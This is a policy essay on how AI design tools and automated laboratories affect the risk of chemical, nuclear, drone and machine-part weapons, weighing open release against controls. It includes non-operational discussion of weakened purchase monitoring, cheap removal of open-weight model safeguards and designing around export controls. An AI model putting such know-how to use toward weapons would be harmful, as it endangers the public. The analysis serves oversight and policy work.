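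Authorities have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but cloud laboratories weaken this form of monitoring. The group warned that purchase records may give "only a partial picture" if a customer buys neither. It suggested that authorities might need to rely more on the laboratory's own records of who logged in and what work they submitted.

Self-driving laboratories are moving from one-off research projects to standard modules that other laboratories can reuse. The group expects them to spread and reduce the need for hands-on experience, but found that they are still most common in advanced research settings. At the group's September 2025 meeting, the members who studied automation agreed that work with toxic chemicals still required human expertise because of cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up. They thought this limited the immediate risk.

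The report proposes a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. In general terms, they are:

- interest in listed or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- repeated or escalating high-risk requests to design software
- attempts to stay anonymous while doing sensitive work
- rapid development of new precursors with no clear commercial or research purpose

Each of these signs could also describe an honest customer. A drug company develops new chemicals quickly and keeps them secret, and a university toxicologist asks about poisons every day. The signs are therefore more useful for deciding which customers to question than which to block. The group wants member states and technical experts to refine the list in workshops and update it as the technology changes.

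The working group's recommendations on monitoring are modest. It says the OPCW should keep following AI through regular assessments and expert meetings. For automated laboratories, the OPCW should also talk to the leading developers and run exercises that test realistic uses. It should keep a list of companies that offer planning software, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and tell those companies about the treaty. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and Hotchkiss and Mousannif say in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left the politics to member states and the director-general. If the OPCW follows the group's advice, it will know much more about automated laboratories, but regulating them will still be up to governments.

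### Safeguards for automated laboratories

An automated laboratory does many customers' work in one place, where its operator can check all of it. That could make it easier to supervise than 100 separate laboratories, though much depends on whether operators do check the work.

According to Brockmann and colleagues, new customers generally have to provide personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment. They warn that limited screening might not deter someone who can hide their identity and intentions. A stricter operator could confirm the affiliation with the institution, ask what the work is for, and then limit new customers to routine experiments until they had a record with the laboratory.

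King recommends several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose everything the AI system can do. One layer would restrict the system's ability to buy materials by itself. Inventory limits would have a similar effect. If a laboratory stocked only the small amounts its approved experiments needed, neither a customer nor an agent could use it for large-scale production without a delivery that someone had to approve. However, honest customers would sometimes have to wait for materials.

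King would also require a person to authorise high-risk experiments. The reviewer needs enough information, time, authority and competence to refuse. If a laboratory receives 400 jobs a day and refers 5% of them to a reviewer, that person has 20 to read and can telephone a customer about a strange one. If it refers half, the reviewer has 200 and will probably start approving them unread. The operator therefore has to decide which work is hazardous or irreversible enough to need a person. Good reviewers may also get harder to find, because scientists who have never done an experiment by hand are less likely to recognise a bad one.

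Audit logs record what customers asked for and what the machines did. King wants them to be tamper-resistant and detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct an incident. A log of commands is not enough, because it records only what the software told the equipment to do. A reading from a balance or a flow sensor is better evidence that a machine dispensed a liquid. Logs mostly help after an incident, though they may deter misuse by customers who know the laboratory keeps them.

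Independent safety interlocks are physical devices that stop equipment when conditions become dangerous. A gas detector, for example, might close a valve directly, without going through the laboratory's main software, so it would still work if an intruder took over that software and changed an experiment's temperature or ingredients. But interlocks respond to leaks, heat and pressure, so they would not stop a harmful experiment that stayed within safe limits.

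All these measures depend on the operator. A well-run cloud laboratory might apply every one of them to its customers, but someone who bought similar equipment and ran it privately would face none. As automated equipment becomes cheaper and more modular, checks on the companies that sell it will matter more.

### What would show that the physical barrier is falling

The most direct evidence would come from trials in real laboratories. Testers could ask people with no chemistry training to make a harmless chemical that requires demanding laboratory skills, and randomly give half of them an AI system. If four of 50 succeeded without AI and 30 of 50 with it, the argument from tacit knowledge would be much weaker. Companies such as Signature Science (2026) already design laboratory tests of this kind in chemistry and biology. In biology, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*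 (2026) reports that a RAND team is looking at whether AI agents reduce the expertise someone would need.

Automated laboratories' own records could show how much they still depend on skilled people. King points out that software that chooses experiments quickly is of little benefit if people must do a lot of hidden work to keep it running. A laboratory could count how often its technicians rescue a failing job. A fall from one job in five to one in 200, across many kinds of chemistry, would mean that the equipment had taken over much of the troubleshooting that novices find hardest. It would be more worrying if the laboratories could also handle toxic materials without specialists, or move from small samples to large batches without more expert work.

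If most customers are still experienced scientists who want to save time, automation is mainly making experts faster, but if people without scientific training regularly get complicated chemistry done, it is replacing skill. Police investigations could eventually show that skill is being replaced too, if they began to find people with no relevant background who had got past the design stage. A lack of such cases would be weaker evidence, because very few people try to build these weapons and governments keep some attempts secret.

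## The case for open tools and laws against harmful conduct

Almost everyone who uses design software wants to make something harmless. Supporters of open tools argue that controls on software mostly burden honest chemists and engineers, and that governments should instead pursue the few people who build or use weapons.

The features that make a design tool useful often make it dangerous too. Drug companies use models that predict toxicity to discard poisonous candidates early, and the 2022 demonstration used such a model to look for toxic molecules instead. Software that simulates an overheating reactor helps engineers prevent accidents. A parcel drone can take medicine to a village cut off by a flood, and an army may want a similar airframe to defend its country.

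Suppose 100,000 people use a tool and ten of them want to hurt someone. An identity check that takes an hour would take honest users about 100,000 hours in total, which is a year's work for roughly 50 people. That time is well spent if the check prevents a chemical attack, but hard to justify if all ten download another tool instead, as supporters of open tools expect.

### Laws against making and using weapons

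Weapons laws apply whatever software the maker used. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans any chemical that someone intends as a weapon, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that an AI tool designed it.

A 2018 New Jersey law illustrates the choice between controlling conduct and controlling information. One part makes it a crime to 3D-print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, and another makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state the digital instructions for printing one. Someone who wants open tools could support the first part and oppose the second, because a person can break the second without anyone making a gun.

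The main weakness of this approach is that punishment usually comes after the harm. Laws against making or possessing a weapon let police arrest the maker before an attack, but police have to find the maker first, and a home-printed gun has no serial number to trace. Prosecution also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or a government that runs a secret weapons programme.

Laws on conduct also depend on disputed definitions. In August 2026 a US judge ruled that the federal firearms agency could not decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally becomes a firearm, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026).

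### Knowledge that is already public

Much of what a design tool offers is also in textbooks, patents and research papers. In the 1960s, three young physicists produced a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. If the information is already public, restricting one more source may achieve little.

Two American judges disagreed in 2016 about how much further harm could come from publishing files for printing guns. Judge Jones, who dissented, wrote that information about all kinds of lethal devices was readily available online, and that people had already downloaded the files in question hundreds of thousands of times. Judge Davis (2016), writing for the majority in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, replied that the publisher planned to release many more files, so most of the possible harm had not happened yet. He accepted that small arms might already be widespread,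 but said the world was not yet full of people able to make untraceable ones "with virtually no technical skill".

Davis's reply is persuasive because public information varies in how much work it leaves the reader. A textbook explains a principle, while someone with a finished file may need only a machine and some material. The important measure is uplift, which is how much the AI raises a person's chance of completing a task above what it would be with the resources they would otherwise have. A tool that repeats the textbook gives a trained chemist almost no uplift, but it might give a novice a good deal.

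Agents could weaken the argument further. If an agent can turn a public description into a finished design, the description's harmless record so far is less reassuring. But restricting one open tool achieves little if several others can already do this equally well. The argument is therefore strongest for old designs, expert users and tools with close substitutes.

### Outside scrutiny and defensive research

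Outsiders can run an open tool as often as they like, change it and see what happens. Some developers release their models partly because they believe that public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing does, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

Defenders need the tools too, for instance to look for gaps in the chemical lists, as the OPCW's advisers suggest. A government laboratory doing this work might not want to send its questions to a company's servers, because they would reveal which gaps it was worried about. With an open tool, it could do the work on its own computers.

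A company could also give vetted researchers access to a restricted tool, so this work does not require openness, but the company would then be choosing its own critics.

Scrutiny is also less useful for open-weight models than for ordinary software. When a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can send most users a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one and cheaply remove its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model, and standard tests often miss the change. This is a particular problem for design tools, because adapting a general-purpose model to a field such as chemistry usually involves retraining it.

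### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Restrictions tend to favour people who have institutions behind them. A vendor that verifies its users might ask for a university email address, a business registration or a reference. A chemist at a large drug company can supply these in minutes, but a two-person start-up in a country the vendor knows little about may wait weeks or get no reply.

*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) describes an example of the work that open models allow. The two researchers, at Telkom University in Indonesia, trained an open-weight model from the French company Mistral to improve molecules and plan how to make them. They did not need Mistral's approval because the model had a permissive licence. A compressed version of the trained model can run on a single consumer graphics card. The model still made chemical errors and sometimes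 invented references.

The wider evidence is suggestive but indirect. The code-sharing website GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice the 2023 total, and saw a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues also cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. They acknowledge that few studies have measured the benefits of open-weight AI itself, and these figures don't separate design tools from chatbots.

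Carefully written rules could avoid some of the unfairness. The Bandung project used a fairly small model, and a rule aimed only at the most capable tools might not cover it. Governments could also fund a service that helps small laboratories complete verification. Poorer countries also have an interest in preventing misuse, because those with few hospitals would find it harder to treat the victims of an attack.

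### Design files as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a design file partly resembles a blueprint or a technical book. If courts treat such files as speech, the government will need a strong justification to ban them. The longest legal fight over this question is about design files for guns and has little to do with AI.

von Sohsten (2026), in *Is Code Protected Speech?*, traces the fight to Cody Wilson, who co-founded the Texas organisation Defense Distributed in 2012. The next year it released files for the Liberator, the first working handgun that people could make entirely by 3D printing. Within days the State Department ordered it to remove them. Officials said that posting the files where foreigners could download them amounted to exporting weapons data without approval.

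Defense Distributed took the files down, sued in 2015 and asked to publish while the case continued. The appeals court refused in 2016. Judge Davis reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would violate the publisher's rights for a time, while wrongly allowing publication would leave them online "essentially forever". He did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Jones objected that officials had already prevented publication for more than three years, and that even a short loss of free speech is an irreparable injury.

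The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let Defense Distributed distribute files. A State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on free speech grounds.

A group of states sued to keep the State Department's controls but lost on appeal in 2021. First Amendment Watch's *Three-Judge Panel Vacates Injunction; Reduces Limitations on Circulation of 3D-Printed Gun Files* explains that the appeal concerned whether judges could review the rule change at all. Control then passed to the Commerce Department. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, by the gun-control group Everytown, had warned that Commerce's rules exempt published material. However, the department requires a licence to post some gun files online. According to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related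 Articles* (2021), the requirement covers files that software can turn, with little or no extra work, into machine instructions for a complete gun or its main part.

Defense Distributed also challenged the New Jersey law, and an appeals court ruled on that case in February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous court that computer code is not automatically speech. Ransomware is code too, she pointed out, and a law against distributing it does not violate the First Amendment merely for that reason. Judges should consider:

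- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Under this test, purely functional code has no First Amendment protection. Defense Distributed had not described its files in enough detail for the judges to apply the test, and it had turned down a chance to add detail. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether gun files are speech. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* says the ruling confirmed that states may restrict such files, but the court did not go that far.

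In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the files convey information, as blueprints do. They say the files make nothing by themselves, because someone still has to supply software, equipment, materials and judgement. The lawyers prefer the approach of another appeals court, which in 2000 treated source code as speech and considered its function only when deciding how far the government could regulate it.

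New Jersey filed its opposition to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) on 25 November, and as of 2 December the Supreme Court's docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case. The petition also covers which state's courts should have heard the case, so the justices could take it and still not rule on code. California and San Francisco sued distributors of gun files in February 2026. One distributor, a Florida company, responded by suing on free speech grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

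It is hard to say how these rulings would apply to AI design tools. Under Krause's test, source code looks expressive when a chemist publishes it so that colleagues can check a method. A file of trained parameters looks more functional, because people run its millions or billions of numbers and hardly ever read them. The lawyers' point about human judgement would also weaken as agents and automated equipment took over more of the steps between a file and an object.

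The government may be able to restrict a tool even if a court decides that it is speech. In 2001 an appeals court treated software for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a law against distributing it. The First Amendment also doesn't bind foreign governments. The speech argument is therefore a serious obstacle to some American laws, but it does not show that open release is safe.

### Opening a tool by degrees

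Davis's comparison of the two mistakes also applies to AI models. A developer can release a withheld tool later but cannot take back published weights. But withholding the tool delays any medicine a chemist could have used it to find.

Staged release, also called tiered release, is a compromise. The developer opens the tool a little at a time and looks at the evidence before each step. For a tool that designs molecules, the stages might be:

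1. The developer's own staff and a few outside experts test the tool.
2. Verified researchers use it on the developer's servers.
3. Anyone can use it there, with limits and monitoring.
4. Anyone can download it.

The developer can reverse the first three stages by closing accounts or adding limits, but not the fourth. The fourth stage therefore needs stronger evidence, including tests of what the tool can do with its safeguards removed.

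Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach for advanced general-purpose models, in which the degree of openness is proportional to how safe a model has been shown to be. They want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and publish test methods. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that supports specific safety claims with evidence. Specialist design tools could follow the same procedure, though testers would need different thresholds for a molecule generator and a program that designs lighter brackets.

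Evidence from the early stages is limited because people behave differently when a company can see their requests. A year without misuse on the developer's servers is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after people download the tool. Özcan and colleagues also warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety.

Competition is another difficulty, because a careful developer gains little time by restricting a tool if a rival releases an equivalent one the next month. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high CBRN risk, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best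 closed ones, depending on the task. That delay could give suppliers and governments time to prepare.

Supporters of open tools may also worry that the last stage will never come. A developer can always ask for one more test and has a commercial reason to keep charging for access. It would help to publish a deadline by which the developer must either release the tool or explain which specific risk prevents its release.

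### What would change a supporter's mind

Supporters of open tools claim that other sources already provide most of the help these tools give. If novices with an open design tool did much better in a trial than novices with textbooks, the internet and older software, that would be evidence against the claim. A comparison with people who had no help would prove little, because it wouldn't show how much the tool adds to those other sources.

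Criminal cases could provide more direct evidence. Suppose police recover 200 illegal printed guns in a year and trace the design of each. If 180 came from files that have circulated for a decade, restrictions on new tools would have prevented few of them. If 180 came from a tool released that year, and the makers had previously tried and failed with older files, the argument that the knowledge was already available would be much weaker. The number of makers caught before anyone fired a gun would also matter, since the case for open tools relies on the law to stop them.

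The burden of restrictions can also be measured. A developer could publish how long it takes to approve users, by country and size of laboratory, and how many honest applicants it turns away. If a small university in Indonesia got access as quickly as a Swiss drug company did, the fairness argument against restrictions would be much weaker.

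## How much AI design help adds for chemicals, reactors, drones and machine parts

How much a design tool adds to someone's chance of building a weapon depends on which step was holding them back before they had the tool. People who want controls on these tools think they add a lot, while those who would guard materials or rely on laws against harmful conduct think they add much less.

Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of getting a workable design, a 5% chance of then getting the materials and a 10% chance of making the product properly. They need all three, so their overall chance is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If an AI tool makes a workable design certain, the chance rises to 0.5%, or one in 200. People who want controls on the tools can correctly point out that the risk is now five times as high. People who prefer to guard materials are also right that 199 in 200 novices would still fail, and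 that halving the chance of getting the materials would halve the new risk.

A perfect design tool helps much less if good designs were already easy to find. If a novice already has a 90% chance of a workable design, the tool raises their overall chance of success by only about a ninth.

In real projects, unlike in this example, people try again after a failure, and a general-purpose model that helps with the design may also give advice on the later steps. But the example still suggests what to look for in each field: what the tools do for legitimate users, which step was hardest before AI, and what misuse is publicly known.

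### Chemicals: proposing a molecule and making it

Chemists can use AI to propose a molecule and plan how to make it, but many proposals fail when tested. In a 2024 antibiotic project, researchers at Stanford and McMaster universities built a model that proposes molecules together with the steps for making them, because earlier generators often proposed molecules that nobody could make. The team chose 70 of about 25,000 candidates and ordered them from Enamine, a chemical supplier in Ukraine, which was able to make 58. Six of those worked against a drug-resistant bacterium in the laboratory, but four of the six did not dissolve in water, so the team could test only two in mice.

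That is a good result by the standards of drug discovery, but it took a professional supplier and a microbiology laboratory to find the six molecules that worked among the 70 that looked promising on a computer.

Success rates look much higher later in the process, after companies have dropped their weak candidates. A 2024 count of drugs discovered with AI found that 80–90% had passed first-phase clinical trials, which mainly test safety, and about 40% had passed second-phase trials, which test whether a drug works. The first rate is above the industry average and the second is close to it, but both come from a small number of drugs.

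In materials science, researchers can struggle to agree on what counts as a success. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported in 2023 that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The robots did make powders quickly, but outside chemists argued that the team had misidentified many of them.

These results are two or three years old, and newer tools probably do better, but they still show why a large number of proposals is poor evidence of danger. The 40,000 molecules in the 2022 toxic-molecule demonstration were at the same stage as the 25,000 antibiotic candidates before anyone chose which to order. A drug company can tolerate a high failure rate because it can openly order 70 molecules and test them all, while someone working in secret would struggle to do either.

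Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, asked specialists how AI would affect each stage of developing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published the study, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded it. Most of the core questions on chemicals got 17 to 34 answers. Respondents strongly agreed that AI can help predict toxicity and design new molecules. They were more doubtful about production, which still takes skilled chemists and suitable facilities, and many thought the claim that AI could automate most of its stages was overstated. Bajema and Zarka describe the overall effect on chemical weapons as incremental.

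They also judge that AI helps people with some background in chemistry more than it helps complete beginners. Many of the experts they interviewed said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. If this is right, trained chemists who have never worked on weapons are a greater concern than complete novices. Trained chemists are numerous, and nearly all of them have legitimate reasons to use the software, so a check that asks only for professional credentials would let a dangerous one through.

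### Reactors: faster engineering, the same scarce material

Engineers design a power reactor to release heat steadily for decades. They test a design by simulating how neutrons, heat and coolant move through the core. AI can help set up these simulations, replace slow ones with fast approximations and write up the results. Much of the work is paperwork, and in 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, announced that it would work with Microsoft on software to draft the engineering and safety reports for licence applications.

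A reactor company that saved a year of engineering time this way would still have to get a licence, a site, nuclear fuel and a great deal of money, which remain the hard parts of building a reactor.

Designing a nuclear weapon is a different problem from designing a civil reactor, so a tool that is good at reactor work is not automatically good at weapons work. The basic science is published, but governments keep the important design details secret, so public AI models have little to learn from. Bajema and Zarka expect commercial AI to overlap with weapons work much less in the nuclear field than in chemistry or biology.

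Governments, by contrast, can train private models on their own classified data. But their progress may be slow because AI specialists and weapons scientists seldom work in the same teams or institutions. Bajema and Zarka also think bureaucracy could delay or derail an ambitious project.

Their respondents thought AI could make parts of a nuclear programme more efficient by speeding up simulations, helping to troubleshoot production and improving the manufacture of some non-nuclear components. They were sceptical that 3D printing and robotics would help much with the most specialised parts. A country starting its first programme would probably gain more than an established nuclear power that has already refined its designs. But AI cannot produce enriched uranium or plutonium, and in their view it does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a programme.

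The second recent assessment, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), drew on workshops that more than 300 people attended. It received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It covers general-purpose models and does not treat chemical weapons separately. The Federation considers AI unlikely to let terrorists or other non-state groups build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term.

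The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about radiological attacks, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and about attacks on nuclear sites. Even a radiological attack that killed few people could cause panic and long economic disruption. AI could make such an attack easier to plan and coordinate. As a result, the federation says, the main limit on non-state groups is shifting from knowledge and coordination towards access to material.

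The two assessments agree that AI helps least with obtaining nuclear or radioactive material. Bajema and Zarka stress that assembling and maintaining nuclear systems also takes hands-on experience, whereas the Federation of American Scientists expects lack of knowledge to hold back fewer people in future. They differ partly because a radiological attack is much simpler than a nuclear weapons programme. If the Federation is right, guards, inspectors and accounting for radioactive sources will have to stop some people whom lack of knowledge would once have stopped.

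Both rely on expert judgement, and neither measured how much AI helps anyone. Most respondents to the Vienna survey came from the United States and its allies, and they answered before the current generation of models came out. Bajema and Zarka say they relied on experts because there were few historical cases or good data sets to study. They also warn that their conclusions could change quickly if AI gets better at controlling robots that do hands-on work. The conclusion about nuclear material should last longest, because people would still need to obtain uranium however good a model's advice becomes.

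### Machine parts: from a good drawing to a part that fits

In engineering, researchers can give an AI system a design task and score the result by computer. Scores have risen quickly but vary a lot depending on what the test requires.

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. Some tasks began with a written description of a part, some involved building a part and then editing it, and 40 involved rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing. The score combined how closely the shape matched a reference part and whether the dimensions were right. A part whose volume was off by 1% got no credit for volume.

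The best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It averaged 61% overall and 85% on the drawings, which implies about 45% on the 60 tasks that began with text. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because a system got credit for a dimension only if the checking software could find and measure it in the file.

The difference between text and drawing inputs matters for misuse. A complete engineering drawing already contains the design, so a system that turns it into a CAD file mainly saves a few hours of drafting. Turning a text description into a part takes more engineering knowledge, and an untrained person would get the most help from a system that could do it. The best system on this test got its lowest score on that task.

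Other tests of rebuilding have produced higher scores. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) reports that general-purpose models working from pictures of mechanical parts have produced shapes that overlap with the originals by up to 96%. But a high overlap doesn't guarantee that a part will work, because a bolt hole two millimetres out of place hardly changes the overlap but stops the bolt from going in.

Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, looked more closely at whether the results would be useful to an engineer. The team, at Zhejiang University in China, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of jobs taken from engineering practice. All 12 designs it produced from written requests met the listed requirements, and 11 were geometrically valid solids. Each took between 23 minutes and a little over three hours.

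GPT-6 Astra had much more trouble making parts fit together. In three jobs, it had to work from drawings of several parts from one assembly. One set fitted together, one had overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled because of missing features and wrong dimensions. Zou and colleagues also asked the model to rebuild 11 existing designs so that an engineer could change their dimensions later. Only four were valid and remained so after all ten changes the researchers tried. Even some of the successful designs made from text had gaps and missing connections that the listed requirements had not covered.

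A machine's parts must fit together, so for anything with moving pieces the assembly results are more relevant than the scores for single parts. But three assembly jobs are too few to give a reliable success rate, and getting parts to fit together is an ordinary engineering problem that CAD companies have good reason to solve.

Tests on optical devices found a similar gap between producing a valid design and producing one that does its job. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) set 26 tasks involving devices such as chips that separate light into different wavelengths. GPT-6 Astra had about two hours for each task and cost about $37 per task in model fees. On the 16 open-ended tasks, all its designs met the requirements for manufacturing and safe operation, but only two met the performance targets. Across all 26 tasks, which included recreating ten published devices, it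 met the targets on five, or 19%. Two other systems tied with it and none did better. Optical chips differ greatly from brackets and valves, so these results are only indirect evidence about machine parts.

Despite these results, AI can be useful to engineers, as GPT-6 Astra's work on the stent showed. But the researchers had defined the problem for the model, and a person without engineering training would have to define it themselves or trust the model to do so.

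### Wings and rockets

Airframe design is a good test of what AI adds to older software, because engineers have used automatic optimisers on wings for decades. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and standard optimisers on shaping a wing to produce as much lift as possible per unit of drag when flying just below the speed of sound, as an airliner does.

Each wing in this test is described by 38 numbers. Each agent and most of the optimisers could get up to 4,096 rough estimates from an AI model, at about a second each. They could also run 32 full airflow simulations, each taking about 30 hours of processor time. After each simulation, they chose the next wing to test, much as in the shelf-bracket example.

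An agent running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found wings about as good as those from the strongest optimisers. The comparison was not quite even, because most of the optimisers started with results from 62 earlier simulations that the agent did not have, and the agent and optimisers used different amounts of computing. Making the agent write reflections on its results or plan several steps ahead did not consistently help.

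Across all the methods, 4,009 of the 6,629 requests for a full simulation (60%) returned no score. Many failed because the software could not divide the space around an unusual wing into the small cells it needed for the calculation. The fast model sometimes gave such wings high scores, so a user who relied on it alone could have chosen a wing that the full simulation could not score.

An engineer who already had a good optimiser would have gained little from this agent. It is less clear why GPT-6 Astra did so much better than a standard optimiser on the stent. Part of the reason may be that it is a stronger model than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The stent task also had far more adjustable values than the wing task and allowed fewer simulations. A conventional optimiser struggles to learn from so few tests which of so many values matter, while a model with some engineering knowledge can make a sensible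 guess. With 38 values and more simulations, that knowledge may help less.

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) compared language models with one experienced amateur at designing a hobby rocket in simulation. On the first task, which was to reach a set altitude, with some credit for cost and safety, the best general-purpose model scored 75.7 and the person 76.6. On a harder task that rewarded landing close to a target, the best model scored 71.8 and the person 91.6. A small model that Simonds trained on these tasks outperformed the large models and the person.

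The large models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, and one amateur is a weak baseline. The small model's result probably matters more for policy. One researcher at a small laboratory got better designs from a modest open-weight model than the leading companies' models could produce, so rules that cover only the largest models would miss such tools.

*RocketSmith* (2026) reports using AI agents to design and 3D-print hobby rockets and launching four of them.

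### Drones and other things that people can buy

AI tools can also design drones. *AGENT* (2025), a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a language model that generates drone designs and predicts how they would perform in a simulator. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), a language model helps write the requirements for a small four-rotor drone in mathematical form. Ordinary software then picks the best combination of parts from catalogues.

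Motors, propellers, batteries and flight controllers can all be bought off the shelf, so designing a small drone mostly means choosing parts that work together. Hobbyists publish combinations they have flown. Finished drones that are ready to fly sell for a few hundred dollars.

In 2016 and 2017, several years before ChatGPT was released, the Islamic State group used modified consumer quadcopters against troops in Iraq. The chance of getting a workable design for a small drone was already close to 100%, so even a perfect design tool can add almost nothing to the design step.

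AI design tools add more when the product someone wants isn't for sale. A government under sanctions might need a drone that flies much further than a consumer model and uses only parts it can make domestically. It would have engineers to check the AI's work and somewhere to test the result, and the tool could save it months of design time. Controls on a commercial design tool might slow such a government a little, but it could probably write or copy the software itself.

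Most machine parts are on sale, so somebody who needs a standard pump or valve has no reason to design one. A design tool becomes useful when a supplier refuses to sell, for instance because the part is on an export control list and the buyer has no licence. The buyer could then try to design a substitute and have it made elsewhere. They would still need the right metal, precise machining and a way to test the part, but the seller's refusal would no longer be enough to stop them. That would weaken controls that depend on the seller. Better design tools could therefore do more to undermine existing controls on machine parts than on chemicals, reactors or drones.

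The availability of ready-made weapons also affects whether groups try to develop unusual ones. Bajema and Zarka point out that groups planning violence compare nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with conventional ones, which are usually much easier to get and control. The experts they interviewed said that most non-state groups, and many governments, stick with methods they already know. Even if AI made a chemical weapon easier to develop, buying a gun could still be far easier. This may reduce how many groups try to develop chemical weapons, but a group that wants mass casualties or a special kind of fear may still choose the harder option.

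### What is publicly known about misuse

Investigators said the attackers in two bombings in the United States in 2025 had used chatbots. On 1 January, a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. He shot himself just before the explosion. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives.

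In both cases, officials said that a chatbot had supplied information, but did not say that AI had designed the device. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas attacker already public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. This suggests that the chatbot added little to what he could have found with a search engine, although OpenAI has an interest in saying so. Even when the information is public, a chatbot can save time by gathering it from scattered sources and answering follow-up questions.

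These cases are poor evidence about design tools, and even many more of them would be poor evidence about chatbots. Police usually report that an attacker used AI because they found the conversations on a phone or computer. They seldom explain which other sources the attacker used, whether an earlier attempt without AI had failed, or whether the attacker used anything from the chatbot in the device. Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the AI made a difference.

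Other cases never become public. AI companies see the requests their models refuse and the accounts they close, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. A person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any company. Governments keep some plots secret, and a state weapons programme would hide its use of AI. The public record therefore probably misses the most skilled users, who Bajema and Zarka say also have the most to gain.

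The engineering tests compare AI systems with one another, with older software or, in the rocket study, with one experienced amateur. None of them measures uplift, which would require a trial comparing novices with and without an AI agent. An agent that scores 61% on a benchmark could make a large difference to what novices achieve, or almost none.

On present evidence, design has seldom been the hardest step for someone who wants to cause harm. Machine parts that nobody will sell are a partial exception.

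| Field | What AI does for legitimate users | Hardest step before AI | Publicly known misuse | What design help adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Proposes molecules and ways to make them, many of which fail when tried | Making and handling the chemical | A 2022 demonstration whose molecules nobody made | Some, mostly for people with chemistry training |
| Reactors | Speeds up simulations and licence paperwork | Getting nuclear material | Few past cases to study | Little without the material, more for governments |
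| Drones | Shapes airframes and chooses parts | Little was hard for small drones, which shops sell | Attacks with modified consumer drones, before chatbots | Very little for small drones, more for special ones |
| Machine parts | Redraws single parts well but has trouble with assemblies | Precise manufacture and fit | Home-printed guns, from files that people designed and shared | Potentially the most, when nobody will sell the part |

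## What safety evaluations measure outside biology

Safety evaluations measure how much an AI tool's design skill would help someone who wanted to hurt people, while engineering benchmarks score how well a part it designs, such as a wing or a bracket, does its job.

Developers publish far fewer results for chemistry than for biology, and very few for reactors, drones or machine parts.

### Question sets, experts, agents and trials

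The cheapest test is a set of questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, asks a model to pick every correct answer from a list, or to write an answer that graders mark against a rubric. A chemistry version might ask why a reaction that runs safely in a flask overheats in a large tank.

A low score is fairly reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much use to someone who needs the answers. A high score is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But a novice might not know what to ask o3, or be able to carry out its advice.

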